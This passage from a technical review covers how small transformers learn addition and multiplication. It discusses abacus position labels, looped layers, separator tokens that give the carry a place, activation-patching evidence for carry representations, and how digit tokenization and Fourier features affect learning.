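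With reversed output, each forward pass needs only one column and the carry into it. The best model also repeats its layers only once, so the loop cannot correspond to stepping through 100 columns. The benefit of looping therefore doesn't seem to come from addition repeating the same step for every column.

Looping also helped without abacus embeddings. When McLeish and colleagues trained models with FIRE or NoPE on numbers of up to 40 digits, a single layer repeated 16 times had about a tenth of the parameters of 16 different layers and generalized better. They suggest that looping matters more when the encoding helps less.

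Other looped designs can depend on the exact number of repetitions. According to a comparison in *Position as Probability* (2025), one addition model with a preset number of steps worked perfectly at that number and failed completely with fewer or more. By contrast, McLeish and colleagues report that their one-layer looped model's predictions stayed the same when the loop continued beyond 16 repetitions.

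### The largest trained label

Abacus embeddings have a hard limit, because a label that never occurred in training has an untrained vector. If the training numbers have up to $n$ digits and the random start is at most $k$, the largest label on an operand digit is

$$k + n - 1.$$

With 20-digit numbers and $k = 100$, that is 119. An answer with an extra digit can reach 120.

McLeish and colleagues increased $k$ to 101 to test sums of two 120-digit numbers, whose answers can have 121 digits. Five looped models trained on 20 digits all scored at least 95% up to that length. Reducing $k$ to 75, 50 or 25 shortened the range. Raising $k$ to 175 with 30-digit training numbers allowed labels up to 204, which is 6.8 times the training length and the largest ratio they report.

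The highest labels are also the least reliable because they occur so rarely. With $k = 175$ and 40-digit training numbers, label 214 appears on an operand only when the random start is 175 and the number has 40 digits, while a label in the middle of the range appears with many different starts. The models had trouble with these high labels, and McLeish and colleagues expect longer training to help.

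The limit makes it easy to misread how far a model generalizes. One that adds 100-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 20 digits has already trained on all 100 position labels, but not on any number that uses more than about 20 of them at once.

### Subtraction, multiplication and sorting

Models trained on an equal mix of addition and subtraction generalized to much longer numbers on both. For multiplication, McLeish and colleagues used four layers repeated four times and eight times as much compute. Trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the models were almost perfect within that range, while FIRE models struggled with the longest products. Cho and colleagues, comparing the two methods, point out that the results were much weaker beyond the training range. As with coupled labels, matching the digits in each column is not enough for multiplication.

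The sorting results show more clearly what the labels contribute. The models learned to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and the tests made the numbers longer, the lists longer, or both. The table gives exact match in per cent for eight-layer models:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3 | 68.6 | 67.3 |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
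| Up to 20 numbers of up to 20 digits | 14.7 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Abacus embeddings helped with longer numbers but did worse than FIRE on longer lists, probably because they encode a digit's place within its number but not which number the digit belongs to. In a list of 30 numbers, all 30 units digits have the same position label.

With both encodings combined, looped models were worse than standard ones at sorting whole lists outside the training range (2.6% against 4.5%) but better at finding the smallest number (68.5% against 49.7%).

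### What abacus models might compute

No published study appears to have traced the circuit inside a model trained with abacus embeddings, so researchers have to infer its algorithm from its behaviour. The only internal evidence from McLeish and colleagues is a plot of how a looped model's predictions change with each repetition during a 100-digit sum. The correct digits become more probable, but the plot does not show which operand digits the model reads or how it finds the carry.

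The behaviour suggests a column-by-column method. Because of the random starts, any label can mark the units column in training, so a routine tied to one fixed label would fail. The model also has to handle 100 columns in one problem after seeing at most about 20. A rule that relates each label to the next would meet both requirements.

It is less certain whether the model always carries correctly. A random 100-digit sum has only about a 0.4% chance of containing a carry that passes through four or more columns each totalling 9. A model could get every such sum wrong and still score above 99%.

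Other studies have looked more closely at related cases. Quirke and colleagues ran causal tests on carry signals in small plain-order models, and Cho and colleagues examined attention maps for coupled labels. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) replaced each attention head's output with its average while models did reversed addition and subtraction, then compared which heads mattered for each task. This method can show whether two tasks share heads, but not what the heads compute. These experiments also did not involve abacus embeddings.

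### Unfamiliar distances

Longer sums contain new positions and move matching digits farther apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested the effect of distance alone by keeping the text at 256 tokens and varying how far apart related tokens were.

Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay. They trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens and were tested on shorter and longer ones. Eight-layer models did well on the trained delays with every encoding but lost accuracy on the other delays, even though no position was new. NoPE did best, followed by ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Rotary embeddings, which most current language models use, did worst.

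Training on a wider range of delays extended the range over which the models worked, but by less than the increase in the training range. Small models with NoPE struggled to learn the task even at the trained delays, while the other encodings were more stable. This could matter for arithmetic research, where many models are small.

These results suggest that training every position label is not enough if the model finds digits by their distance. Cho and colleagues saw this when testing addition, where ordinary labels with random starts did not generalize well. Shared labels avoid the problem because the model doesn't need distance to find digits. But copying involves no carries, so the experiment does not test whether labels help with them.

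Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, offer a theory of when such a search can work. They consider one attention head that uses only the tokens' positions. They fit it to a task at a short length, apply it unchanged at a longer one, and calculate the share of new positions at which it gives its highest score to the right token.

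For a relative encoding, the score $\kappa(d)$ depends only on the distance $d$. Suppose it has a single highest point, at distance $d^*$. Once the text is long enough, the head always attends to the token $d^*$ positions back. It can find the previous token, or the fifth token back, at any length, but it cannot copy the first half of a text into the second half, because the distance it needs is half the text's length and grows as the text gets longer.

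Trained models with one layer and one head followed this pattern. Models with rotary embeddings, trained on lengths up to 20 and tested at length 60, were 87% accurate at finding the previous token and 100% accurate at finding the token five positions back, but only 10% accurate at copying. Across 35 combinations of encoding and task, the calculated score separated the six that generalized from the 29 that did not.

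In a reversed sum of two $n$-digit numbers, the digits needed for the next answer digit are $n$ and $2n+1$ tokens back. These distances stay the same within a sum but grow with the length of the numbers, as in copying. With abacus embeddings, the label of the needed digits is always one higher than that of the digit just written, regardless of the numbers' length.

The theory also applies to positions beyond the largest trained label. Han and colleagues show that if labels are learned, the head does no better than chance at finding a target among positions whose labels were not trained.

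But the theory does not cover everything a model must do to add. Han and colleagues state that their main theorem does not apply to addition, because its targets depend on what the tokens are. Models with more heads and layers also avoided some of the predicted failures. For example, an ALiBi model with two layers and four heads found the previous token perfectly, although the theory gives a single ALiBi head a score of zero. The theory therefore helps explain why alignment is hard for simple position-based attention, but it does not address carrying.

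### Errors that remain after alignment

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) studies carrying in a tiny one-layer model trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with zero-padding and digits in the usual order, such as 49+07=056. These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so training covered every case of the column rule before the model was given a three-digit number to add.

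The first test used the same sums, written with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056. The exact match of a model with ordinary position labels fell from 92% to 0.08%. Simplified versions of coupled labels, abacus embeddings and the symmetry-based encoding of Sabbaghi and colleagues also scored close to zero. Only adding the longer layout to the training data helped much, raising exact match to 44%.

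This is weak evidence against abacus embeddings. Shintani's version learned only 43% of the two-digit sums it trained on, and its plain-order, padded format differs from the one McLeish and colleagues used. A one-layer model also has trouble with carries in plain order, whatever position labels it uses.

The next experiment, which is more informative about carrying, started with a model that had coupled labels and had trained on both layouts. Its exact match on true three-digit sums was still below 1%, because it treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign of whether there was a carry. The training data didn't distinguish the two, since when two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit is 0 or 1 and always equals the carry.

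Extra examples aimed at this confusion made the model favour the correct hundreds digit, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not. In sums with no carry into the hundreds, the model got the top two digits right 69% of the time, up from almost never. It got the whole answer right in only 3% of these sums, because the lower digits were usually wrong.

Shintani then added examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. Exact match rose to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31% to 42% for a control with the same amount of extra data. When a larger two-layer model got the top digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens. Its tens digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Training that targeted this error raised exact match on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

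The order of these stages may be specific to this tiny model and its training data, and Shintani did not trace the circuits behind them. But the experiments show that a model can have place-value labels and learn the layout, yet still carry incorrectly. Similarly, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that long carry cascades still caused errors when fixed spacing aligned the digits. Reversed digit order, which simplifies carrying, therefore probably contributes much to the success of abacus embeddings on long sums. McLeish and colleagues used reversed order throughout their main addition experiments, so their results do not show how well the labels would work without it.

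### Why general text is harder

There is no clear public evidence that any major pretrained language model uses abacus embeddings. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them among proposed remedies for poor arithmetic. McLeish and colleagues showed that adding abacus embeddings to FIRE or rotary embeddings improves performance on long sums, but they did not test either combination on ordinary language.

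One obstacle is that the labels require single-digit tokens, while some language models put up to three digits in a token. Another is that when numbers are written in the usual order, counting from the start gives the 6 in 653 and the 4 in 49 the same label, although one is a hundreds digit and the other a tens digit. Counting from the end would fix this for numbers already in the text, but while a model is writing a number, the number of remaining digits is unknown. McLeish and colleagues propose reversing every number in the input and output with a simple text-processing rule.

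Such a rule would also have to define what counts as a number. In a date, a telephone number or a software version such as 3.10, digits with the same label may be unrelated. If the count restarts after every symbol, the comma in 12,500 splits one number into two parts with separate sets of labels.

Training would also need care. McLeish and colleagues trained their models to predict only the answer to each sum, whereas language models usually learn to predict every token in a text. When they trained the models to predict the question too, all the models did worse with the same amount of computing. The researchers suggest that longer training might remove the difference.

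## Separators and layout: giving the carry a place in multiplication

Place-value labels help less with multiplication, where a column can add up many digit products and the carry can be much larger than 1. Several studies have therefore looked at where in the text a model works out this carry, and whether a different layout makes it easier to learn.

### What one column requires

The product of the digits $a_i$ and $b_j$ belongs in column $i+j$, so the products in column $c$ add up to

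$$S_c = \sum_{i+j=c} a_i b_j.$$

If $\gamma_c$ is the carry into the column, the answer digit and the next carry are

$$d_c = (S_c + \gamma_c) \bmod 10, \qquad \gamma_{c+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{S_c + \gamma_c}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

In 5176 × 9739 = 50,409,064, the thousands column (column 3) combines four products: 6 × 9 + 7 × 7 + 1 × 3 + 5 × 9 = 151. A carry of 8 comes in from the right and makes 159, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 15. The whole calculation is:

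| Column | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 0 | 45 | 44 | 85 | 151 | 72 | 81 | 54 |
| Carry in | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

In multiplication, the carry out of a column also depends on the carry into it more often than in addition. Column 4 above totals exactly 100 with an incoming carry of 15. If that carry were 14, the digit written in column 4 would be 9 instead of 0, and the digit in column 5 would be 3 instead of 4. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the carry can be as large as 35, as in 9999 × 9999.

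Overlap between partial products causes much of the difficulty. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained one-layer models to multiply five-digit numbers and varied which digits of the multiplier could be nonzero. With reversed output and only the units digit allowed to be nonzero, exact match was 99.3%. When the first and last digits could be nonzero, the model got eight of the ten answer digits right at least 96% of the time. It got the other two, where the partial products overlap most, right only 34% and 43% of the time. When all five digits could be nonzero, accuracy in the middle of the answer fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

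Writing out the partial products doesn't help if the model still has to add them all at once. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that split 983 × 43 into six simple products and computed them correctly, but then answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required the model to add as many as nine terms in one step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. Cho and colleagues' multiplication scratchpad avoids this by writing out the addition as well.

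### A space before every digit

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* is about models that write the product directly, highest digit first. The researchers trained a transformer with six layers, four attention heads and 4.8 million parameters on a million products of two four-digit numbers. They padded the operands to four digits and the answers to eight, and chose the examples so that products with many carries were well represented. They compared two formats, shown here for 653 × 49:

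- Compact: 0653*0049=00031997
- Spaced: 0 6 5 3 * 0 0 4 9 = 0 0 0 3 1 9 9 7

Each space is a separate token. The compact model reached 1% exact match, while three spaced models with different random starting weights reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

A transformer predicts each token at the position just before it. In the compact format, that position usually holds the previous answer digit. In the spaced format, it holds a space, which the researchers call the next digit's prediction slot. They suggest that the spaces help because a slot only has to predict the next digit, whereas a digit's position in the compact format must also represent that digit.

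The spaced models learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the two middle digits last. The compact model never learned the middle digits, even in 200,000 training steps, so it scored only 1% despite learning some of the other digits. The outer digits were probably easier to learn because their columns involve fewer products, and because the highest digit depends mainly on the rough size of the two numbers. The paper calls this pattern carry-chain order, but carries travel from the units upwards, so that order would put the highest digit last.

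The same pattern appears without separators. In *Shattered Compositionality*, models that multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends inward, whichever order they wrote them in.

### A ring of carries

To see how the spaced models represent the carry, the researchers plotted the residual stream at the prediction slots along the few directions in which it varied most. The vectors formed full or partial rings. After block 3 (the paper calls the layers blocks and numbers them from 0 to 5), the angle around the ring at the slot for column 3 followed the incoming carry, from 0 up to 30. After block 5, the vectors were instead grouped by the answer digit the model was about to write.

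Products with no carries, such as 1021 × 1022, filled only short arcs of the ring. Those with a carry into every column from 1 to 7, such as 5176 × 9739, filled nearly all of it, because their carries take many values. Each plot comes from a single trained model.

The ring alone doesn't prove that the model uses the carry it encodes, so the researchers used activation patching to test this. They matched each target product with a source product that had the same or nearly the same sum of products in the column but a different incoming carry. They counted how often a patch changed the digit to the one implied by the source's carry.

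For column 3, with a carry of 5 in the source and 10 in the target, patching any single position after block 0 or 1 had this effect in at most 11% of cases. Patching the column's own slot had it in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4, while patching any other position had almost no effect. The result after block 5 is only a check on the method, because by then the vector at the slot alone determines the output.

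The researchers also varied the difference between the two carries. In column 3, the digit moved by exactly the expected amount in 95–100% of cases, whatever the difference. The digits in columns 1, 2 and 7 behaved similarly, but those in columns 4 to 6 shifted only partly.

These patches can't show whether the slot holds the carry or the column's full total, $S_c + \gamma_c$. Suppose the target's products sum to 151 and its carry is 12, which gives 163 and the digit 3. A source with the same sum and a carry of 8 gives 159 and the digit 9. If the patch changes the 3 to a 9, it could have transferred either the 8 or the 159. A source whose products sum to 154 would distinguish these cases. With a carry of 8, its total is 162, so transferring the total would produce a 2, while transferring only the carry would still produce a 9. The researchers acknowledge that they need pairs like this. The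 ring is some evidence for the carry, since it is ordered by carry before the last block.

### A relay between neighbouring slots

Column 4 works differently. Patching its own slot had no effect up to block 3 and changed the digit as predicted in only 15% of cases after block 4. Patching the slot for column 5 after blocks 2 and 3 changed column 4's digit as predicted in 36–39% of cases. The model writes column 5 first, and that digit depends on the carry into column 4, which affects the carry from column 4 to column 5. The model therefore seems to assemble the carry into column 4 at column 5's slot and pass it to column 4's slot. The researchers did not identify the attention heads that do this.

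The slots for columns 1 and 7 reached their full effect by block 1 in all three models. This is easy to explain for column 1, whose carry comes from a single product. Column 7 has no products of its own, so its digit is the final carry. If the models worked through the columns from right to left, one block at a time, this carry should appear last. Its early appearance suggests that the models find the leading digit another way, perhaps by estimating the size of the product.

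The remaining errors were mostly in columns 3 and 4, and the wrong digit was nearly always off by 1. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this. But the model's input vectors for the digits 0 to 9 lie in order around a circle, so a small error in the answer digit's angle would also produce a neighbouring digit.

### Learning the same task without separators

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, also studied products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers lowest digit first, without spaces, and trained two-layer models with four heads on 80,800 examples. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1% exact match, and a 12-layer model did no better. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits between the hundreds and the highest.

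The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when trained with implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example included the partial products and running sums between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight tokens from the start of these intermediate steps, until only the question and answer were left. The model had to carry out the removed steps internally.

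Attention maps suggest how the model did this. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each operand and stores the result in the residual stream at the current position. The hundreds digit depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with the carry. At the position of the digit $b_2$, one head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$ while another attends to $a_0$ and $b_2$. When the model later writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to this position and to others that hold the remaining products. Bai and colleagues describe the pattern as a tree.

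Most of these storage places are ordinary digit tokens, so a model can keep intermediate results there without separators. One, however, is a "#" that marks the end of the question and holds no digit. The tree is less well tested than the carry in the spaced models, because averaged attention maps don't show that the model depends on each stored product. Probes do support the general account, since they recovered the column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from this model than from the one with ordinary training.

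Both studies found Fourier features, components of a digit's vector that repeat with a fixed period. In the final layer of Bai and colleagues' successful model, the digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Six Fourier terms explained about 99% of the variation in these vectors. For ten random values, six terms would explain about 56% on average.

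In another experiment, Bai and colleagues dropped the written working and trained two second-layer heads to predict $S_c + \gamma_c$ at each answer digit, alongside the usual training on the answer. This raised exact match to 99%. Two layers can therefore represent the calculation even without separators, and the model fails under ordinary training because that training doesn't find a solution.

Ordinary training doesn't always fail either. Shen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with one token per digit and no separate tokens for spaces. It got 73% of products of two four-digit numbers right in plain order with zero-padding, the same basic layout in which the compact model got 1%. But it was about 25 times as large as the compact model, and its training data included many products of short numbers. Qiu and colleagues found in 2024 that adding such easy examples to the training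 data of a deeper model with reversed output raised its accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 8.7% to 99.9%.

The 1% result also comes from a single training run. The gap to the three spaced runs is large, but a second compact run might have learned the middle digits. All the runs used one model size and one operand length, so it isn't clear how much separators would help at other sizes or lengths.

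### Does the layout create the distance?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, in which a middle digit depends on many digits scattered through the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long distances come from writing the problem as a single line of text and processing it with a transformer. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only nearby digits.

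Wei multiplies two binary numbers on a grid, starting with the digit product $a_i b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. At each step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where each row collects the products with the same place value. A row that reaches 2 or more in that column sends a carry to the next row. Both the moves and the carries involve only neighbouring cells. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the rows collect 1, 2 and 1, lowest place first. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the next row, which then becomes 2 and does the same. The result is 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9.

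A network with 321 parameters learned this update rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It uses only a cell's immediate neighbours and applies the same rule repeatedly until nothing changes. In tests on random pairs, it made no errors multiplying numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length.

This is good evidence that the steps of multiplication can be local, but weaker evidence about what a network can discover, because Wei's grid starts with the partial products already computed and the network was trained on the correct next state for random stages of the algorithm. The highest digits of a product still depend on the lowest digits of the operands. The grid spreads that dependence over many short steps, and longer operands require more of them.

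The layout alone wasn't enough. Transformers trained on the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it. Wei attributes this to attention weights learned on small grids spreading differently over large ones, and argues that layout and architecture have to fit each other. The experiments used only binary numbers, whereas decimal columns have larger products and carries. They also didn't include transformers that write an answer one token at a time, so they don't test what separators do.

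### Why a space might help

The spaces give each digit a free slot and also nearly double the number of tokens, from 18 to 35 in the example above. The network therefore has more positions at which to compute and store intermediate results. Research on filler tokens, which have no useful content (rows of dots, for example), shows that models can use such positions.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), researchers trained small transformers to solve 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models learned short cases with or without filler tokens, but learned longer ones only with them. When the researchers froze the earlier layers and retrained the last attention layer to answer from only some of the filler tokens, its predictions improved as more tokens were made available.

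In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found a similar effect in two large pretrained models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Fillers between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. When the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in its internal vectors at the early fillers, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer.

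Brauer and colleagues also replaced the stored vectors at the filler positions with those from another system of equations. This moved the other system's answer from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, although the model produced that answer in only 6.4% of cases. The fillers therefore held information that affected the answer. But they all came before the answer, while the separators in multiplication also appear between the answer's digits.

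Separators might also help with alignment, since doubling the distance between neighbouring digits could make it easier for attention to tell them apart. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because zero-padding already fixes every digit's position in the compact format. Another possibility is that separators act as neutral tokens, which *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) suggests can help an attention head count the positions it attends to.

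The separators study proposes putting spaces only in the operands or only in the answer, trying a different filler token, and training several models per format with the same amount of computing. Spaces in the answer provide both free slots and extra positions, however, so success there wouldn't show which of the two matters. Two more formats would help: one with all the spaces in a block just after the equals sign, and one with no spaces but with position labels twice as far apart. If only one explanation were right, the results should be roughly as follows:

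| Format | Free slot | Extra computation | Wider spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces only in the answer | Helps | Helps | May help partly |
| Spaces only in the operands | No help | May help partly | May help partly |
| Block of spaces before the answer | Little help | Helps | No help |
| Wider position labels, no spaces | No help | No help | Helps |

The free-slot explanation can also be tested by changing the model's vectors. The model in the separators study uses the same vectors to read digits and to score them as outputs. In the compact format, the vector at a 5 is therefore initially biased towards predicting another 5 as the next token, and the network has to overcome that bias. If this conflict is a large part of the problem, giving the compact model separate input and output vectors should improve its accuracy even without spaces.

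## How many digits a token holds: models trained from scratch

Nearly all the formats so far give each digit its own token. Many language models instead put up to three digits in a token, so 578 is a single entry in the vocabulary. To write 578, a model with single-digit tokens needs three forward passes and chooses among 10 digits in each, while a model with three-digit tokens needs one pass and chooses among 1,000 numbers.

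Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this difference on the output side matters more than how the numbers enter the model. Training computes the loss one token at a time, so the size of a token determines how much of the answer the model must compute in each pass. With single-digit tokens, the loss shows which digit was wrong, but with one token for the whole number, they say, the model gets neither that information nor credit for the digits it got right.

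Training rewards partial knowledge of an answer whether each token holds one digit or a whole number. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 whole-number tokens has a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If it learns only that the answer ends in 8 and spreads its probability evenly over the 100 numbers that do, the loss falls to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A single-digit model's loss falls by the same 2.3 when it learns that the last digit is 8. The whole-number model is still at a disadvantage because its tokens start out as unrelated labels, so it has to learn that 8, 18 and 578 end in the same digit. It also has to work out all three digits in one pass.

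### Separating input from output

A language model normally reads and writes with the same tokens. Baeumel and colleagues instead trained small transformers on every combination of single-digit and whole-number tokens for input and output. For example, a model might read 347 and 231 as one token each but write the answer as three single-digit tokens.

The models had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They learned sums of two numbers with totals of at most 999, written lowest digit first. For each combination, the researchers used 10 random seeds (which fix the starting weights) and 18 training settings, for a total of 720 models. They tested the models on 500 sums kept out of training. There are only about 500,000 possible sums and each full run drew 51 million examples, so nearly all the other sums could appear many times in training.

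The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the five most accurate saved models for each combination:

| Input | Output | Whole answer | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
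| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

With whole-number tokens for both input and output, accuracy is 0.853. Switching only the output to single-digit tokens raises it to 0.986, and switching only the input raises it to 0.989, so either change removes at least nine-tenths of the errors. These accuracies don't support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the output tokens drive performance and the input tokens hardly matter.

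The paper's training curves are its better evidence. At the best settings, models with the same output tokens behaved alike across seeds, and those with single-digit output learned more reliably. An average over the five best models leaves out failed runs, so output tokens may well matter more than input tokens for how often training succeeds. But input tokens clearly affect how accurate a successful model becomes, possibly because single-digit input gives the network six positions for the operands instead of two, and so more room for intermediate results.

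The models that used a single token for each whole number in both the input and the output made most of their mistakes in the units digit, as if they had estimated the sum without calculating it exactly. *Shattered Compositionality* found a similar stage when training digit-by-digit models, which learned the highest digits first.

### What a model has worked out before it writes

The same study tested what the models have computed by the equals sign, just before the first output token. Its "minimal computation hypothesis" is that a model computes only what it needs for the next token, because the loss at that position depends only on that token. A single-digit model that writes the units first should therefore not yet represent the tens and hundreds.

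The probe results were mostly consistent with this. With single-digit output, probes could recover the units digit, but their scores for the later digits stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. With whole-number output, they could recover all three digits by the last layer, as expected, since the vector at the equals sign has to single out 578 from 1,000 candidates. However, the units digit was hard for a linear probe to find when the input also used whole numbers. The low scores for single-digit output are more informative, but the probes tested only one position and might have missed information in another form.

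Writing the highest digit first requires the model to look ahead for carries. Baeumel and colleagues retrained the models in this order and probed the most accurate ones again. For models with single-digit output, the linear probes had these accuracies at the last layer:

| Digit still to come | Input | Lowest digit first | Highest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Single digits | 0.11 | 0.29 |
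| Second | Whole numbers | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Third | Single digits | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Third | Whole numbers | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The later digits became readable although the loss at that position still rewarded only the first digit. The researchers' explanation is that the model needs the carry to get the first digit right and represents later digits as a by-product. A probe could reach only about 0.19 from the carry alone, so 0.29 suggests that the model represents slightly more than the carry, and 0.69 suggests much more.

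The gap between 0.29 and 0.69 is also a problem for the claim about input tokens. Both sets of models wrote single digits and got every test sum right. Only their input differed, yet probes could read the second digit more than twice as often in one set. A whole-number token holds all three digits of an operand, so an attention head that fetches the hundreds digit also fetches the tens and units. That could explain the gap, but nobody has tested it.

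Token size also complicates comparisons between language models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, which split numbers differently. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models with different token sizes without mentioning the difference. Token size may explain some of the differences between models in those papers, but the survey can't show how much.

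### Fourier spikes and usable remainders

If a model's tokens for 8, 18 and 578 start out unrelated, it has to learn from its training data that these numbers share a last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked when models learn this. They examined the learned input vectors of the tokens 0 to 999 for Fourier features like those in the multiplication models.

Let $e(n)$ be the vector for the number $n$, and let $N = 1000$. The Fourier transform measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each frequency $\nu$:

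$$F_\nu = N^{-1/2} \sum_{0 \le n < N} \exp(-2\pi i \nu n)\; e(n).$$

A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers produces a spike at frequency $\nu = 1/10$. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including older systems that learn one vector per word. The spikes also appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

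A spike at period 10 does not guarantee that a model has sorted numbers by their last digit, which is the remainder after dividing by 10. The researchers trained linear probes to read remainders from the vectors and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. In a transformer with about 300 million parameters trained on ordinary text, kappa was 96 for remainders after dividing by 2 and 85 for remainders after dividing by 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, had a stronger period-10 signal after training on the same text, but its probes did no better than guessing.

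The explanation starts with what the Fourier signal measures. Sort the numbers into $T$ groups by their remainder after division by $T$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average vector of group $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the vectors. If $\Phi_T$ is the total signal at period $T$ and its harmonics, then

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell/T} \rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2.$$

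The signal therefore measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the numbers in each group spread around their average. If that spread is large in the directions that separate the averages, the groups overlap.

Fu and colleagues prove that a signal is necessary but not sufficient. If $\Phi_T = 0$, a linear probe cannot beat guessing. But for any $C$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are vectors with $\Phi_T > C$ for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$. (The "necessary" half holds for probes fitted by logistic regression, as theirs were. A boundary placed by hand can sometimes beat guessing even when the averages coincide.)

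They prove the other half by placing each number on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B \left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor.$$

When $T = 10$, $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 2.97, those ending in 1 lie between 5 and 7.97, and so on, so nine cuts separate all ten groups. If $B$ is 31 instead, the numbers ending in 3 lie at 15, 46, 77, up to 3,084, mixed with numbers that have other endings, and the best linear classifier gets only about 11% right. The period-10 signal is the same in both cases because it depends only on $A$.

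Similarly, in the LSTM, variation within the groups masks the differences between their averages. Adding residual connections, a kind of running sum that transformers also use, raised the LSTM's kappa to 85 for division by 2 and 39 for division by 10.

Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping the overall frequencies, left the spikes in the transformer's vectors but made the remainders unreadable. Giving each text a sequence of numbers from other texts reduced kappa for remainders after division by 10 from 85 to 29. So number frequencies are enough to produce spikes, but readable remainders depend on which words and numbers occur together.

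### Why sums that span several tokens teach remainders

Models can also learn remainders from addition alone, if the numbers are long enough to need several tokens. With three-digit tokens, 123456 + 654789 = 778245 becomes two columns:

| | Higher token | Lower token |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to add | 123 + 654 | 456 + 789 |
| Carry in | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 778 | 1,245 |
| Token written | 778 | 245 |

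This is schoolbook addition in base 1,000. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the operand tokens in column $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, the answer token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000.$$

Two three-digit tokens and a carry can combine in 2 million ways, compared with 200 for two single digits and a carry. But carries rarely cascade, because the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one only when the two tokens total exactly 999, which happens in one random pair in 1,000. In plain order, the model still has to compute the carry into the higher token before it writes 778.

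The lower column shows why remainders are useful. Its total is 1,245, but the model has to write 245, so totals must wrap around at 1,000. Points on a circle wrap around automatically. If 1,000 steps make a full turn, 456 and 789 correspond to 0.456 and 0.789 of a turn, which add up to 1.245 turns and end at the same point as 0.245. On a circle with 10 steps, the last digits 6 and 9 correspond to 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn, which add up to 1.5 turns and give the total's last digit, 5.

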